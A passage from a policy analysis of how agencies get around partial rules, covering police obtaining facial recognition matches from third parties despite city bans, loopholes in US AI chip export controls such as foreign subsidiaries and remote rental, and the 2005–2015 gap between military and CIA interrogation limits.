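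The 2022 rules did not cover this because they were written on the assumption that the police would do the searching, as The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* points out. They specified which crimes justified a search, where officers had to send the picture and what they had to report afterwards. Project NOLA had no formal agreement with the city and ran its own software on its own cameras. An officer with the app received matches without filing a request, so there was nothing for a supervisor to approve or for the department to count.

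The ordinance still bound the officers themselves. The ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, argues that it did not allow them to use live recognition from a third party. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) calls this use a clear violation. District Attorney Jason Williams, who had helped draft the 2020 ban as a councilman, disagreed, comparing a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. That comparison is a poor description of 200 cameras checking every passer-by against a list and sending the results to an app that officers had installed, though it may be fair for an ordinary phone call about a crime in progress.

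Project NOLA is weaker evidence of migration than the Leander emails. Police received live matches that the city had not authorised. But Lagarde says he added face matching to review large amounts of video faster, and nobody has shown that he or the police set up the alerts to avoid the ordinance.

Two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, responded by trying to legalise the practice. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) describes their proposal, which would have let police use live recognition to look for missing people and to investigate 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The police could have contracted with Project NOLA or built their own system. The ordinance would have prohibited using the data for immigration enforcement, but a new Louisiana law made it a crime for local officials to refuse federal immigration agents' requests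 for cooperation. Thomas withdrew the proposal after several postponements, citing the need to study its effects and the state law.

The pause covered only the city police. Lagarde said in 2025 that the state police and federal agencies, including the US Marshals, still received automatic alerts. In December he said that Project NOLA also kept sending the city police "unsolicited" tips when it spotted people they were looking for. In late April, the ACLU's Stanley (2026) wrote in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the programme was still operating despite the claimed pause.

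### Banning the results as well as the software

Many cities left an obvious loophole by restricting only their own use of the software. The Markup examined 17 bans, and in six of the cities officials said that police could still get results from elsewhere. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology run by another government body. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use facial recognition provided by businesses. (Northampton's police chief, in Massachusetts, said the same, but an ACLU lawyer thinks she misread the ban.)

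Austin and San Francisco also banned the use of information obtained from facial recognition, but their officers asked for it anyway. The wording made getting the information from another agency a violation rather than a lawful way around the ban, but it did not make this easier to detect. Austin did not control Leander's software, and the result was a name in an email. The police file need not mention how an officer got the name. In Miami, which had no ban, police wrote in arrest reports only that they had identified protesters by "investigative means", and defence lawyers learned about the face searches from journalists.

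Enforcement was weak too. San Francisco's internal affairs division and its police accountability department investigated the requests, but SFist reports that the police department faced no consequences. Its spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined the officers. Residents can sue the city, but only after giving it written notice and 30 days to correct the violation, and it is hard to see how a department could correct a completed search. Secure Justice, a civil rights group, has sued, alleging that it notified the city about the outsourced searches and that the city never fixed the problem, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*.

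Some bans let police use facial recognition results they did not request. Some exception is reasonable because a city can't stop outsiders from emailing its officers, but it gives police a reason to prefer a standing arrangement that supplies results without a request. New Orleans limited this risk in its 2020 ban, which allowed such evidence only if it was not generated "with the knowledge of" the city. An officer who downloads an app to receive alerts could hardly meet that test.

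Austin is trying again with a broader law. In February 2026 the city council unanimously passed the *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a resolution directing the city manager to draft an ordinance. The draft resolution called for a ban on facial recognition, council approval of agreements to use third parties' surveillance technology or information from it, annual reports on violations, and enforcement measures. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* (2026) reported that the final ordinance was due in April. The reports and enforcement measures would add more than the new ban, because the 2020 resolution already prohibited the Leander searches.

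A city could also regulate the private supplier. Portland, Oregon, prohibited businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as restaurants. A similar law in New Orleans might apply to the bars that host Project NOLA's cameras, but only if it covered cameras that point at the street. It would not bind the state police or a suburb's police force.

### What an audit can find

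San Francisco's police found a different kind of workaround in their own logs. Their cameras record the licence plates of passing cars, and they share the data with 319 agencies in California. State law forbids police to share it with federal or out-of-state agencies. Zhou (2026) reports in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* that a routine audit in May 2026 found 299 searches on behalf of such agencies over about a year.

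The searches came through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which had also supplied the face match in 2020. The centre had given night-time access to analysts at a federally funded network, who ran the searches for about three dozen agencies, among them the Drug Enforcement Administration and the tax authorities. Many of the searches concerned serious crimes, including homicide, and the audit found none that mentioned immigration enforcement. San Francisco police ended the centre's access and announced the findings on 17 June.

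The audit worked because San Francisco police could read a log of every search. The analysts had also searched the networks of more than 500 other agencies, none of which had noticed, according to the police chief. San Francisco's audit went back only to May 2025, although the cameras had been running since 2024. Brian Hofer, head of Secure Justice, says that 3,841 agencies outside California made more than 1.7 million queries in 2024 and 2025. He rejects the department's statement that none of them ever had direct access.

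An Austin auditor could not have found the Leander searches this way, because the log was in Leander's Clearview account. Austin could instead require its officers to record every photograph they send out for identification. New Orleans's draft policy would do roughly this, requiring officers to log requests to "any outside entity", along with the approving supervisor, the crime, and whether the request led to a match or an arrest. Dishonest officers could leave out entries, but an auditor could compare the log with the neighbours' records, much as reporters did.

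The four requests eventually came out under San Francisco's reporting requirement, but the letter came about 20 months after the last request. The San Francisco Police Department lists no further facial recognition report for 2023 or 2024, either because there was nothing to report or because nobody reported it.

### The arguments over access

Police argue that refusing an available match can leave a dangerous person free. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," the regional centre's director said. Biometric Update reports that supporters of Project NOLA in New Orleans say it helped find two escaped prisoners within minutes and assisted after the 2025 New Year's Day attack. They also say it helps an understaffed police force. Austin's requests led to some arrests, which supports the police argument, but San Francisco's produced no matches.

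Critics worry first about mistakes. The Post counted at least seven wrongful arrests of Americans after face searches, and six of the seven were Black. Agaro cites Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail after a false match, though he had never been to Louisiana. Human review and a ban on arrests based on a match alone reduce this danger, but a city can enforce those safeguards only if it knows about the search. New Orleans's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, told the Post that once a private body runs the system, "all those guardrails" for police and prosecutors disappear. Ryan Calo, a law professor, calls the arrangement a "shell game" and compares it to police buying files on suspects from data brokers.

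Green asked critics to name cases in which anyone had abused the technology. That is hard to do when the police reported none of the arrests to the council. Lagarde says his system is more accountable than a government one because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. But the hosts don't choose who goes on the watch list, and the passers-by whose faces the system scans have no say.

The police have a reasonable case for asking a council to allow some searches, and the New Orleans council agreed to do so in 2022. That case does not justify getting the searches elsewhere after a council has said no. Kirkpatrick, who supports live recognition, wants the city to run its own system because "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". A city system would be easier for the council to oversee, but its data would also be within reach of the state's immigration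 law. Lagarde says he would refuse to run searches for immigration agents, though the ACLU of Louisiana notes that the agents could subpoena his data.

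## AI chip export controls and foreign subsidiaries

Chinese AI developers have used advanced US chips by renting them in data centres outside China, much as police in Austin obtained face matches from a neighbouring department's software without having the software themselves. US export controls long restricted who could receive such a chip but not who could use it remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes the controls, closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026.

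Developers train frontier models on thousands of AI chips at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the US government wants to stop China and some other countries from training models that could help with weapons or cyber-espionage.

### Who needs a licence

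An export control binds the seller, but it also stays with the chip. A Malaysian firm that lawfully buys Nvidia servers needs a licence, meaning BIS's permission, to resell them to anyone who could not have bought them directly. A sale needs a licence if it meets any one of these tests:

- Where the chip is going. Advanced AI chips need a licence to enter China, most other countries under a US arms embargo, and some countries that BIS thinks smugglers use as transit points.
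- The buyer's name. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers threats to US security or foreign policy. Selling to one of them usually needs a licence even for fairly ordinary US technology.
- Where the buyer's parent has its headquarters. Advanced AI chips need a licence if the buyer, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips go to Singapore or Japan.

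BIS added to these tests over four years, mostly in response to ways around the existing ones.

| Date | Change | Gap it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for powerful AI chips going to China, whoever buys them | Controls aimed at named companies left other Chinese buyers free |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, more countries and the headquarters test | Nvidia had designed chips just under the limits, and subsidiaries could buy abroad |
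| January 2025 | Checks on chip factories' customers | Chinese designers could order advanced chips from factories abroad |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced | Buyers could divert chips through almost any country |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, now suspended | Listed companies could buy through unlisted ones |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Renting a chip did not count as exporting it |

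The US has also loosened the controls at times. BIS announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government also lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China case by case, but not its more powerful Blackwell chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

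### Subsidiaries abroad

Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy the chips it could not import at home. The headquarters test ended this by treating the subsidiary like its parent. (US regulators have faced a similar problem with banks' foreign affiliates in derivatives trading.)

The test works only if the seller finds out who owns the buyer. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, though nobody has proved that they did. Megaspeed says it takes complying with US export law "extremely seriously" (Associated Press, 2026).

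Whether this was legal depends on facts that are not public. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, the sales needed a licence wherever the chips ended up. If its owners were elsewhere but someone shipped the chips to China without a licence, the shipment was illegal. If the chips stayed in South-East Asia and Chinese customers rented them, the rental was probably lawful before November 2026. The $12 billion therefore cannot serve as an estimate of either the chips that reached China or legal use of the gap.

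### The Affiliates Rule

BIS used to generally treat a subsidiary with its own legal identity as a separate company, so a company on the Entity List could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, applied a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. The US Treasury has long used a similar test for financial sanctions.

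Suppose two listed Chinese companies, Alpha and Beta, own 30% and 25% of a cloud company in Japan, and unlisted investors own the other 45%. Neither Alpha nor Beta owns a majority, but together they own 55%, so the rule would cover the cloud company. If Beta sold a 6% stake in the company to an unlisted investor, the total would fall to 49% and the restrictions would no longer apply automatically. Exporters would still have to treat such a large minority stake as a warning sign.

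Ownership through an intermediate company is counted differently, one level at a time. If Alpha owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a Thai factory, Alpha's economic share of the factory is only 30% (0.6 × 0.5). The rule would still cover the factory, because the holding company is covered and owns half of it. If Alpha cut its stake to 49%, the holding company and the factory would both fall outside the rule. A fixed percentage is easy for exporters to apply, but it also lets a listed company work out exactly how much to sell to avoid the rule.

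The rule would add less to controls on advanced AI chips than its breadth suggests, because the headquarters test already covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China. For these chips, the rule would help most with joint ventures such as the Japanese cloud company, which has two large Chinese shareholders but no single parent. The rule would matter more for less advanced technology, much of which the headquarters test does not cover.

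The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce that followed a meeting between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the same truce. Without another extension, the rule will apply again after that date.

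Buzbee's theory that regulators neglect shared problems does not explain this gap well, because BIS had already written a rule that covered it. The gap reopened because the U.S. government bargained over the rule with the country it targeted.

### Renting chips in a third country

In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this position in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from renting chips to customers in places where sending the same chips would have needed a licence. The controls did not bind a Malaysian data centre when it rented lawfully bought chips to a Chinese developer.

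Developers have used this gap. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Kuala Lumpur that March with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases. They used the data to train AI models at a Malaysian data centre, where the company had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips.

In November 2025 the same newspaper described a larger case in Indonesia. Indosat, a telecoms company, bought servers containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million, and INF Tech, a Shanghai company, arranged to use them. The seller, Aivres, was a US company one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres was not on the list, and Inspur's stake was below the Affiliates Rule's 50% threshold. The deal combined a purchase from an unlisted affiliate with remote rental, apparently without breaking any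 export rule.

These reports document Chinese companies using computing power abroad that they could not freely buy for use at home. It is partly an inference that export controls were the cause, because a company may also rent abroad to be near foreign customers or to avoid building its own data centre. Those explanations are less likely in the Malaysian case, because carrying data across a border by hand is an awkward way to train a model if the same chips are on sale at home.

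Smuggling is different because smugglers are subject to the rule and break it. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025, and the conspirators falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Those exports were already illegal, so the rules did not need to cover more companies to prohibit them, but better inspections might have caught them earlier.

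### What the November 2026 rule covers

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. An operator that bought chips for local customers must get a licence before renting most of them to a Chinese developer.

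BIS measures the volume in total processing performance, or TPP, and sets the threshold at 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The Indonesian order of 2,300 Blackwell chips would be roughly seven times the threshold.

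Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal, so some operators that relied on BIS's old opinions could face questions about past business.

Separately, anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS says that these countries present an unusually high risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for this. Smugglers could switch to a sixth country, though the rule allows the Commerce Secretary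 to add one. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

One of several remaining ways around the rental rule is to split a contract across data centres. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s at each of three centres, which would keep each one below the threshold if it had no other such customers. BIS partly anticipated this by counting data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they pool their resources over a network. Training one large model across three sites would probably need such a link, but answering users' questions with a finished model would not, so splitting a contract is more useful for running AI than for training it.

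The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. BIS considers these harmless, but the same chips can train a language model. An operator that doesn't verify what customers say they are running may not notice if one trains a language model instead.

The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia, for example, uses chips that never leave the country. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, proposed a partial remedy, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports might expose some customers, but they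 would not stop a provider that prefers to keep the business.

### The Remote Access Security Act

As Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) explains, US law let the government regulate exports of chips but not remote access to them. BIS therefore tied its November rule to a chip's movement or a change in its use, since export regulations count a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer.

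The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority to apply export controls to the remote use of US technology that could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. This authority would probably cover remote use of chips located in the United States.

The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024 and the current one by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day and has not become law. That referral is the last step listed by the bill tracker Plural Policy.

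Congress may still act through the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for bills restricting chip sales to China. Faisal reports that three bills will be attached, including one that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It is unclear whether the Remote Access Security Act is among them.

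### How much computing power got through

The best-known estimate covers smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US tightened its controls in April 2025. It based the estimate on sales contracts, company filings and people familiar with the deals. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 20,000 chips in a quarter. The same pace for a year would bring the total to 80,000, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range for the year before.

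Neither figure measures the legal routes, because a chip that stays in Malaysia for a Chinese customer is not smuggled. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify rented computing when it announced its rule. The Malaysian and Indonesian cases involved at most a few thousand chips each, but newspapers probably found only some of the contracts.

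Calculating a leakage rate would also require knowing how many chips Chinese developers would have bought without the controls. If that number was one million in 2024, smuggling would have replaced 1% of the lost purchases at the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range, 14% at the median, and 30% if 300,000 chips were smuggled. Rented chips would add to these shares. These numbers are too uncertain to show whether the controls mostly worked or leaked badly.

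### Whether wider coverage would backfire

Supporters of wider controls think it makes little sense to stop a company from buying a chip but let it rent the same one. Gottheimer said the US could not let its adversaries get around the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". The argument is strongest for training, because a developer can rent chips for a few months, train a model and take it home before anyone cancels the contract.

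Opponents fear that customers will turn to other suppliers, especially the Chinese company Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the controls had failed and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urges Congress to keep the defence bill free of measures that would harm the US AI chip industry. The licences for five new countries add to this worry, because a Brazilian bank that has to wait for American permission may consider a Chinese offer instead.

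How many buyers can switch depends on how many chips other suppliers can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. At that output, Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia in South-East Asia or Brazil. Kessler's estimate is more than a year old, and production may have grown since. The November 2026 rule is also meant to limit the alternatives by making it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

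The effect of closing the rental route depends on which chips replace the rented ones, as well as how many. An operator can monitor a rented chip in Malaysia and cut off the customer, and an army is unlikely to put its secret work on a foreign company's computers. Rented chips therefore have a lower h than chips in China in the formula for a partial rule's net benefit. If closing the route pushes a developer to smuggled chips or to Huawei's, the US loses that control. Closing it is still worthwhile while other chips are scarce, because most of the lost rentals will go unreplaced, but it becomes less attractive as Huawei's output grows.

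The rule is too recent to have produced good evidence for the opponents' case, but the opponents will have such evidence if data centres in the five newly licensed countries order Huawei chips in large numbers over the next year.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers in Singapore, but a customer in Singapore could use the same model on servers in China without one.

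This resembles the US position before November 2026, when the controls covered a chip's location but did not restrict remote use. The Chinese gap is probably deliberate. The commerce ministry wants most AI technology to remain freely exportable, and a developer that keeps its model in China can still refuse a customer or withdraw the service.

That reasoning does not explain the draft's exemption for technology already released as open source. The exemption may exist because licensing cannot undo a model's publication. But future open-source exports would also get simplified licensing, so a developer might find it easier to release a model openly than to install it for one foreign customer.

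## Interrogation rules that bound the military but not the CIA

From December 2005 to January 2009, US law limited military interrogators to a published list of techniques but let the CIA use harsher ones. This is the closest historical parallel to AI rules that exempt intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has the same gap today because it does not bind the CIA. The interrogation case has a much fuller public record than any AI case because Senate staff spent nearly four years reading the CIA's own documents.

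### Two standards in one law

Congress passed the *Detainee Treatment Act of 2005* after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq. Section 1002 prohibits any interrogation technique that the Army Field Manual does not list, but it protects only prisoners whom the Defense Department holds or controls. Section 1003 protects the prisoners of every US agency, anywhere in the world. It bans "cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment or punishment", defined as treatment that the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid. The CIA had to obey section 1003 but could ignore the manual. (Vice President Dick Cheney had wanted Congress to exempt the CIA from the ban on cruel treatment as well.)

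As Suleman (2006) points out, whether section 1002 applies depends on who holds the prisoner, not who questions him. A CIA officer who questioned a man in a military prison had to follow the manual. If the CIA took custody of him, the same officer could use other methods.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the War Crimes Act, the Detainee Treatment Act* (2007), a legal opinion written for the CIA, shows how far apart the two standards were. The 2006 edition of the manual listed eighteen techniques, most of which relied on talking. For example, an interrogator could appeal to a prisoner's love for his fellow soldiers but had to be careful not to threaten him. Steven Bradbury, who wrote the opinion, concluded that section 1003 prohibited only treatment that "shocks the conscience", a test from police cases that weighs an official's conduct against the reason for it. Preventing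 a terrorist attack is a very strong reason, so he approved six techniques that were not in the manual. They included slapping a prisoner, feeding him only a liquid diet, and keeping him awake for up to 96 hours at a time.

A general standard gives an exempt agency much more influence over the outcome than a list of techniques does, because the agency supplies the facts used to apply the standard. An inspector can check a technique against a list without knowing why anyone used it. Bradbury's test required him to judge how valuable the interrogations were, and he relied on the CIA's claims about their value. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later found that those claims were inaccurate and that the Justice Department had not verified them.

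### The programme, its contractors and its sites

The main public account of the programme is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). President Bush authorised the CIA to detain suspected terrorists in September 2001, in a secret document that did not mention interrogation. The CIA took custody of its first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, the following spring. On 1 August 2002, the Justice Department approved ten coercive techniques for use on him.

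The committee counted 119 prisoners and found that the CIA had used what it called "enhanced" techniques on 39 of them. Bradbury's opinion, which used the CIA's figures, gives 98 prisoners and says the techniques were used on 30. Interrogators slammed prisoners against walls, kept some awake for up to 180 hours, and used waterboarding, which simulates drowning and made Abu Zubaydah "completely unresponsive". In November 2002, a prisoner at one site died, apparently of cold, after staff left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor.

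Two psychologists working under contract, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, drew up the list of techniques. Both had worked at an Air Force school that prepares American personnel for capture, but neither had been an interrogator. They interrogated some of the most important prisoners themselves and assessed whether those prisoners could psychologically withstand more interrogation. In 2005 they formed a company, and the CIA soon outsourced almost the entire programme to it. The contract could have been worth more than $180 million, and the company had received $81 million by the time the CIA ended the contract in 2009. By 2008, contractors made up 85% of the workforce in the CIA's detention and interrogation unit.

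The CIA could avoid the Field Manual without using contractors. Both sections of the Act depend on who holds the prisoner, so hiring a company did not change which one applied. Outsourcing did, however, affect who was accountable for the work. In 2007 the CIA agreed to protect the company and its staff from legal liability, and it has since paid out more than $1 million under that agreement.

The CIA ran secret prisons abroad, where it still had custody and section 1003 still applied. Bradbury noted that the sites the CIA proposed in 2007 would be outside the area where several ordinary federal criminal laws apply. The CIA also handed prisoners over to foreign governments, a practice known as rendition. Neither section of the Act restricts a foreign government that holds a prisoner itself. One prisoner handed over this way, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, told his Egyptian interrogators in 2002 that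 Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical weapons. He later said he had invented this to escape torture.

### Whether the rule moved the interrogations

The Detainee Treatment Act did not cause the CIA programme, which began more than three years earlier. By April 2006, four months after the Act became law, the CIA had used enhanced techniques on 38 of the 39 prisoners who would ever undergo them. By September 2006, 117 of the programme's 119 prisoners had entered CIA custody. The Act left the existing programme alone and moved little, if any, interrogation from the military to the CIA.

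The Detainee Treatment Act may have reduced coercion at the CIA for a while. Porter Goss, then the CIA's director, suspended the enhanced techniques in December 2005 because of uncertainty about what section 1003 allowed. The leakage rate was therefore probably close to zero, and perhaps negative. But that rate is a poor measure of how serious the gap was, because the CIA programme was already running.

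An older rule did influence where the CIA held one prisoner. The CIA had concluded that US military bases were the best places to hold people, but as the capture of Abu Zubaydah approached in March 2002, it chose a secret site in a foreign country. The committee found that it did so partly because it would have had to declare him to the International Committee of the Red Cross if it held him on a military base. The prisoner, the rule and the reason all appear in the CIA's records, so this is a documented case of an activity being moved to avoid a rule. However, it concerns only one decision, and avoiding the Red Cross was only part of the motive.

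Bradbury suggested another connection between the two standards, arguing that officials could accept strict limits for the military because "they had the option of transferring a high value detainee to CIA custody". If he was right, officials accepted the strict rule partly because the gap existed, and closing it in 2005 might have produced a looser manual for everybody. But Bradbury was defending the CIA's methods, and he named no prisoner whom the military had transferred for harsher treatment. He did describe transfers in the other direction, when the CIA sent its remaining fourteen prisoners to the military prison at Guantánamo Bay in September 2006.

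### What the 2007 order allowed

In June 2006, the Supreme Court ruled that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires humane treatment of prisoners, applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Congress then let the President interpret the article for the CIA. Bush did so in *Executive Order 13440* (2007), issued on 20 July, the same day as Bradbury's opinion.

The order banned torture, other serious violence and insults to a prisoner's religion. It also banned extreme personal abuse "for the purpose of humiliating or degrading the individual". Because this ban depended on purpose, the CIA could argue that it did not cover the same act done to obtain information. The CIA's director had to find that a prisoner was linked to al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated group and probably had useful intelligence. The director also had to conclude, on professional advice, that the methods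 were safe for that person. The order guaranteed prisoners food, water, shelter, clothing, protection from extreme heat and cold, and medical care, but it did not mention sleep.

A White House statement, *President Bush Signs Executive Order* (2007), said the order provided "clear rules". It named no permitted techniques, so the public could not tell what the CIA was allowed to do. On a call with reporters, reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *Transcript of Conference Call with Senior Administration Officials on the Executive Order*, an official called the Field Manual "the gold standard" and said it was far above Common Article 3's baseline. The administration itself thus described the military's rules as stricter, so the order was not an equivalence clause.

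The CIA made little use of the freedom it had kept. It used the approved techniques on one more man, Muhammad Rahim. It repeatedly deprived him of sleep in 2007 but obtained no intelligence it thought worth circulating. It last used the techniques that November and held no prisoners after April 2008.

### From a veto to a statute

| Period | Prisoners in military custody | Prisoners in CIA custody |
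|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to January 2009 | Field Manual, by statute | General ban on cruel treatment, with Executive Order 13440 from July 2007 |
| January 2009 to November 2015 | Field Manual, by statute | Field Manual, by executive order |
| Since November 2015 | Field Manual, by statute | Field Manual, by statute |

Congress first tried to close the gap in an intelligence bill that would have limited the CIA to the manual's techniques. Both houses had passed it by February 2008, but Bush vetoed it on 8 March, and the House failed to override him. The Congressional Research Service's *Interrogation of Detainees* describes a similar limit in a second bill, on withdrawing troops from Iraq, which did not become law either.

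Supporters of the exemption had a serious argument for keeping methods secret, since the manual is public and the CIA believed that many of its prisoners had trained to resist interrogation. They also argued that the manual's limits suited ordinary soldiers better than a small group of specialists. Bradbury wrote that the CIA's interrogators were 43 years old on average and had each received more than 250 hours of training.

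Early in the programme, the CIA used the enhanced techniques for more than three months before it began training interrogators, and it put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge of the site where the prisoner died. Interrogators used enhanced techniques on at least 17 prisoners without approval from headquarters. The committee examined 20 of the CIA's best-known claims of success and found all of them wrong in important respects. The CIA maintained that some of these prisoners had provided valuable intelligence, but conceded that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, favoured applying the manual to all government staff and contractors. In a statement published by Human Rights First, he said that the harm from harsher techniques had "far outweighed" the value of the information.

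The programme also weakens the argument that internal and congressional overseers can make up for an exemption. Supporters of separate AI rules for national security make the same argument. The CIA did not brief its own inspector general until after the prisoner's death, by which time it had held at least 22 people. Most members of the Senate committee learned about the programme on the day Bush announced it publicly. The CIA's overseers often did not know what there was to examine, which is a different problem from Ashley Deeks's worry that overseers will not understand secret AI systems.

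President Obama closed most of the gap on his second full day in office with *Executive Order 13491* (2009). It applied the manual to prisoners held by any US agency in an armed conflict, revoked Bush's 2007 order, and told the CIA to close its prisons, though the agency could still hold people briefly in transit. It also barred interrogators from relying on Bush-era Justice Department opinions, so the six techniques lost both their authorization and their legal justification. Agencies also had to give the Red Cross access to prisoners, which the CIA had denied in Abu Zubaydah's case.

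In its response to the Senate committee, the CIA (2013) credited this order with ending the programme, and its director promised never to restart it. But the CIA had held no prisoners for months before Obama took office, so the order removed the authority for a programme that had already stopped. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, warned that a future president could reverse the order "with the stroke of a pen". She and Senator John McCain, who had written the 2005 limits, therefore sought a statute.

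### Whom section 1045 binds

Section 1045 of *Public Law 114–92* (2015), the defence authorisation act for 2016, made the manual's limits legally binding on most of the government. It protects anyone who, during an armed conflict, is in the custody or effective control of "an officer, employee, or other agent" of the United States or is held in a US government facility. If the manual requires approval from a Pentagon official and another agency has no such official, that agency must follow a substantially equivalent process.

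Congress also limited what the Pentagon can put in the manual. Reviews must ensure that its practices do not involve the use or threat of force. The manual must stay public, and the Pentagon must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. Without these conditions, a defense secretary could have loosened the rule for every agency by adding a secret annex.

Contractors who interrogate prisoners for the government are probably covered as "other agents". But the interrogation rule does not name them, while the next part of section 1045, on Red Cross visits, names contractors and subcontractors. A defence lawyer could argue that Congress left them out on purpose. This would matter most if a company held a prisoner in its own building, because the rule on facilities mentions only facilities of a government department or agency. Pentagon contracts largely avoid the problem because DFARS's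 *237.173-1 Scope*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, prohibits contractor staff from interrogating detainees, but that prohibition does not govern CIA contracts.

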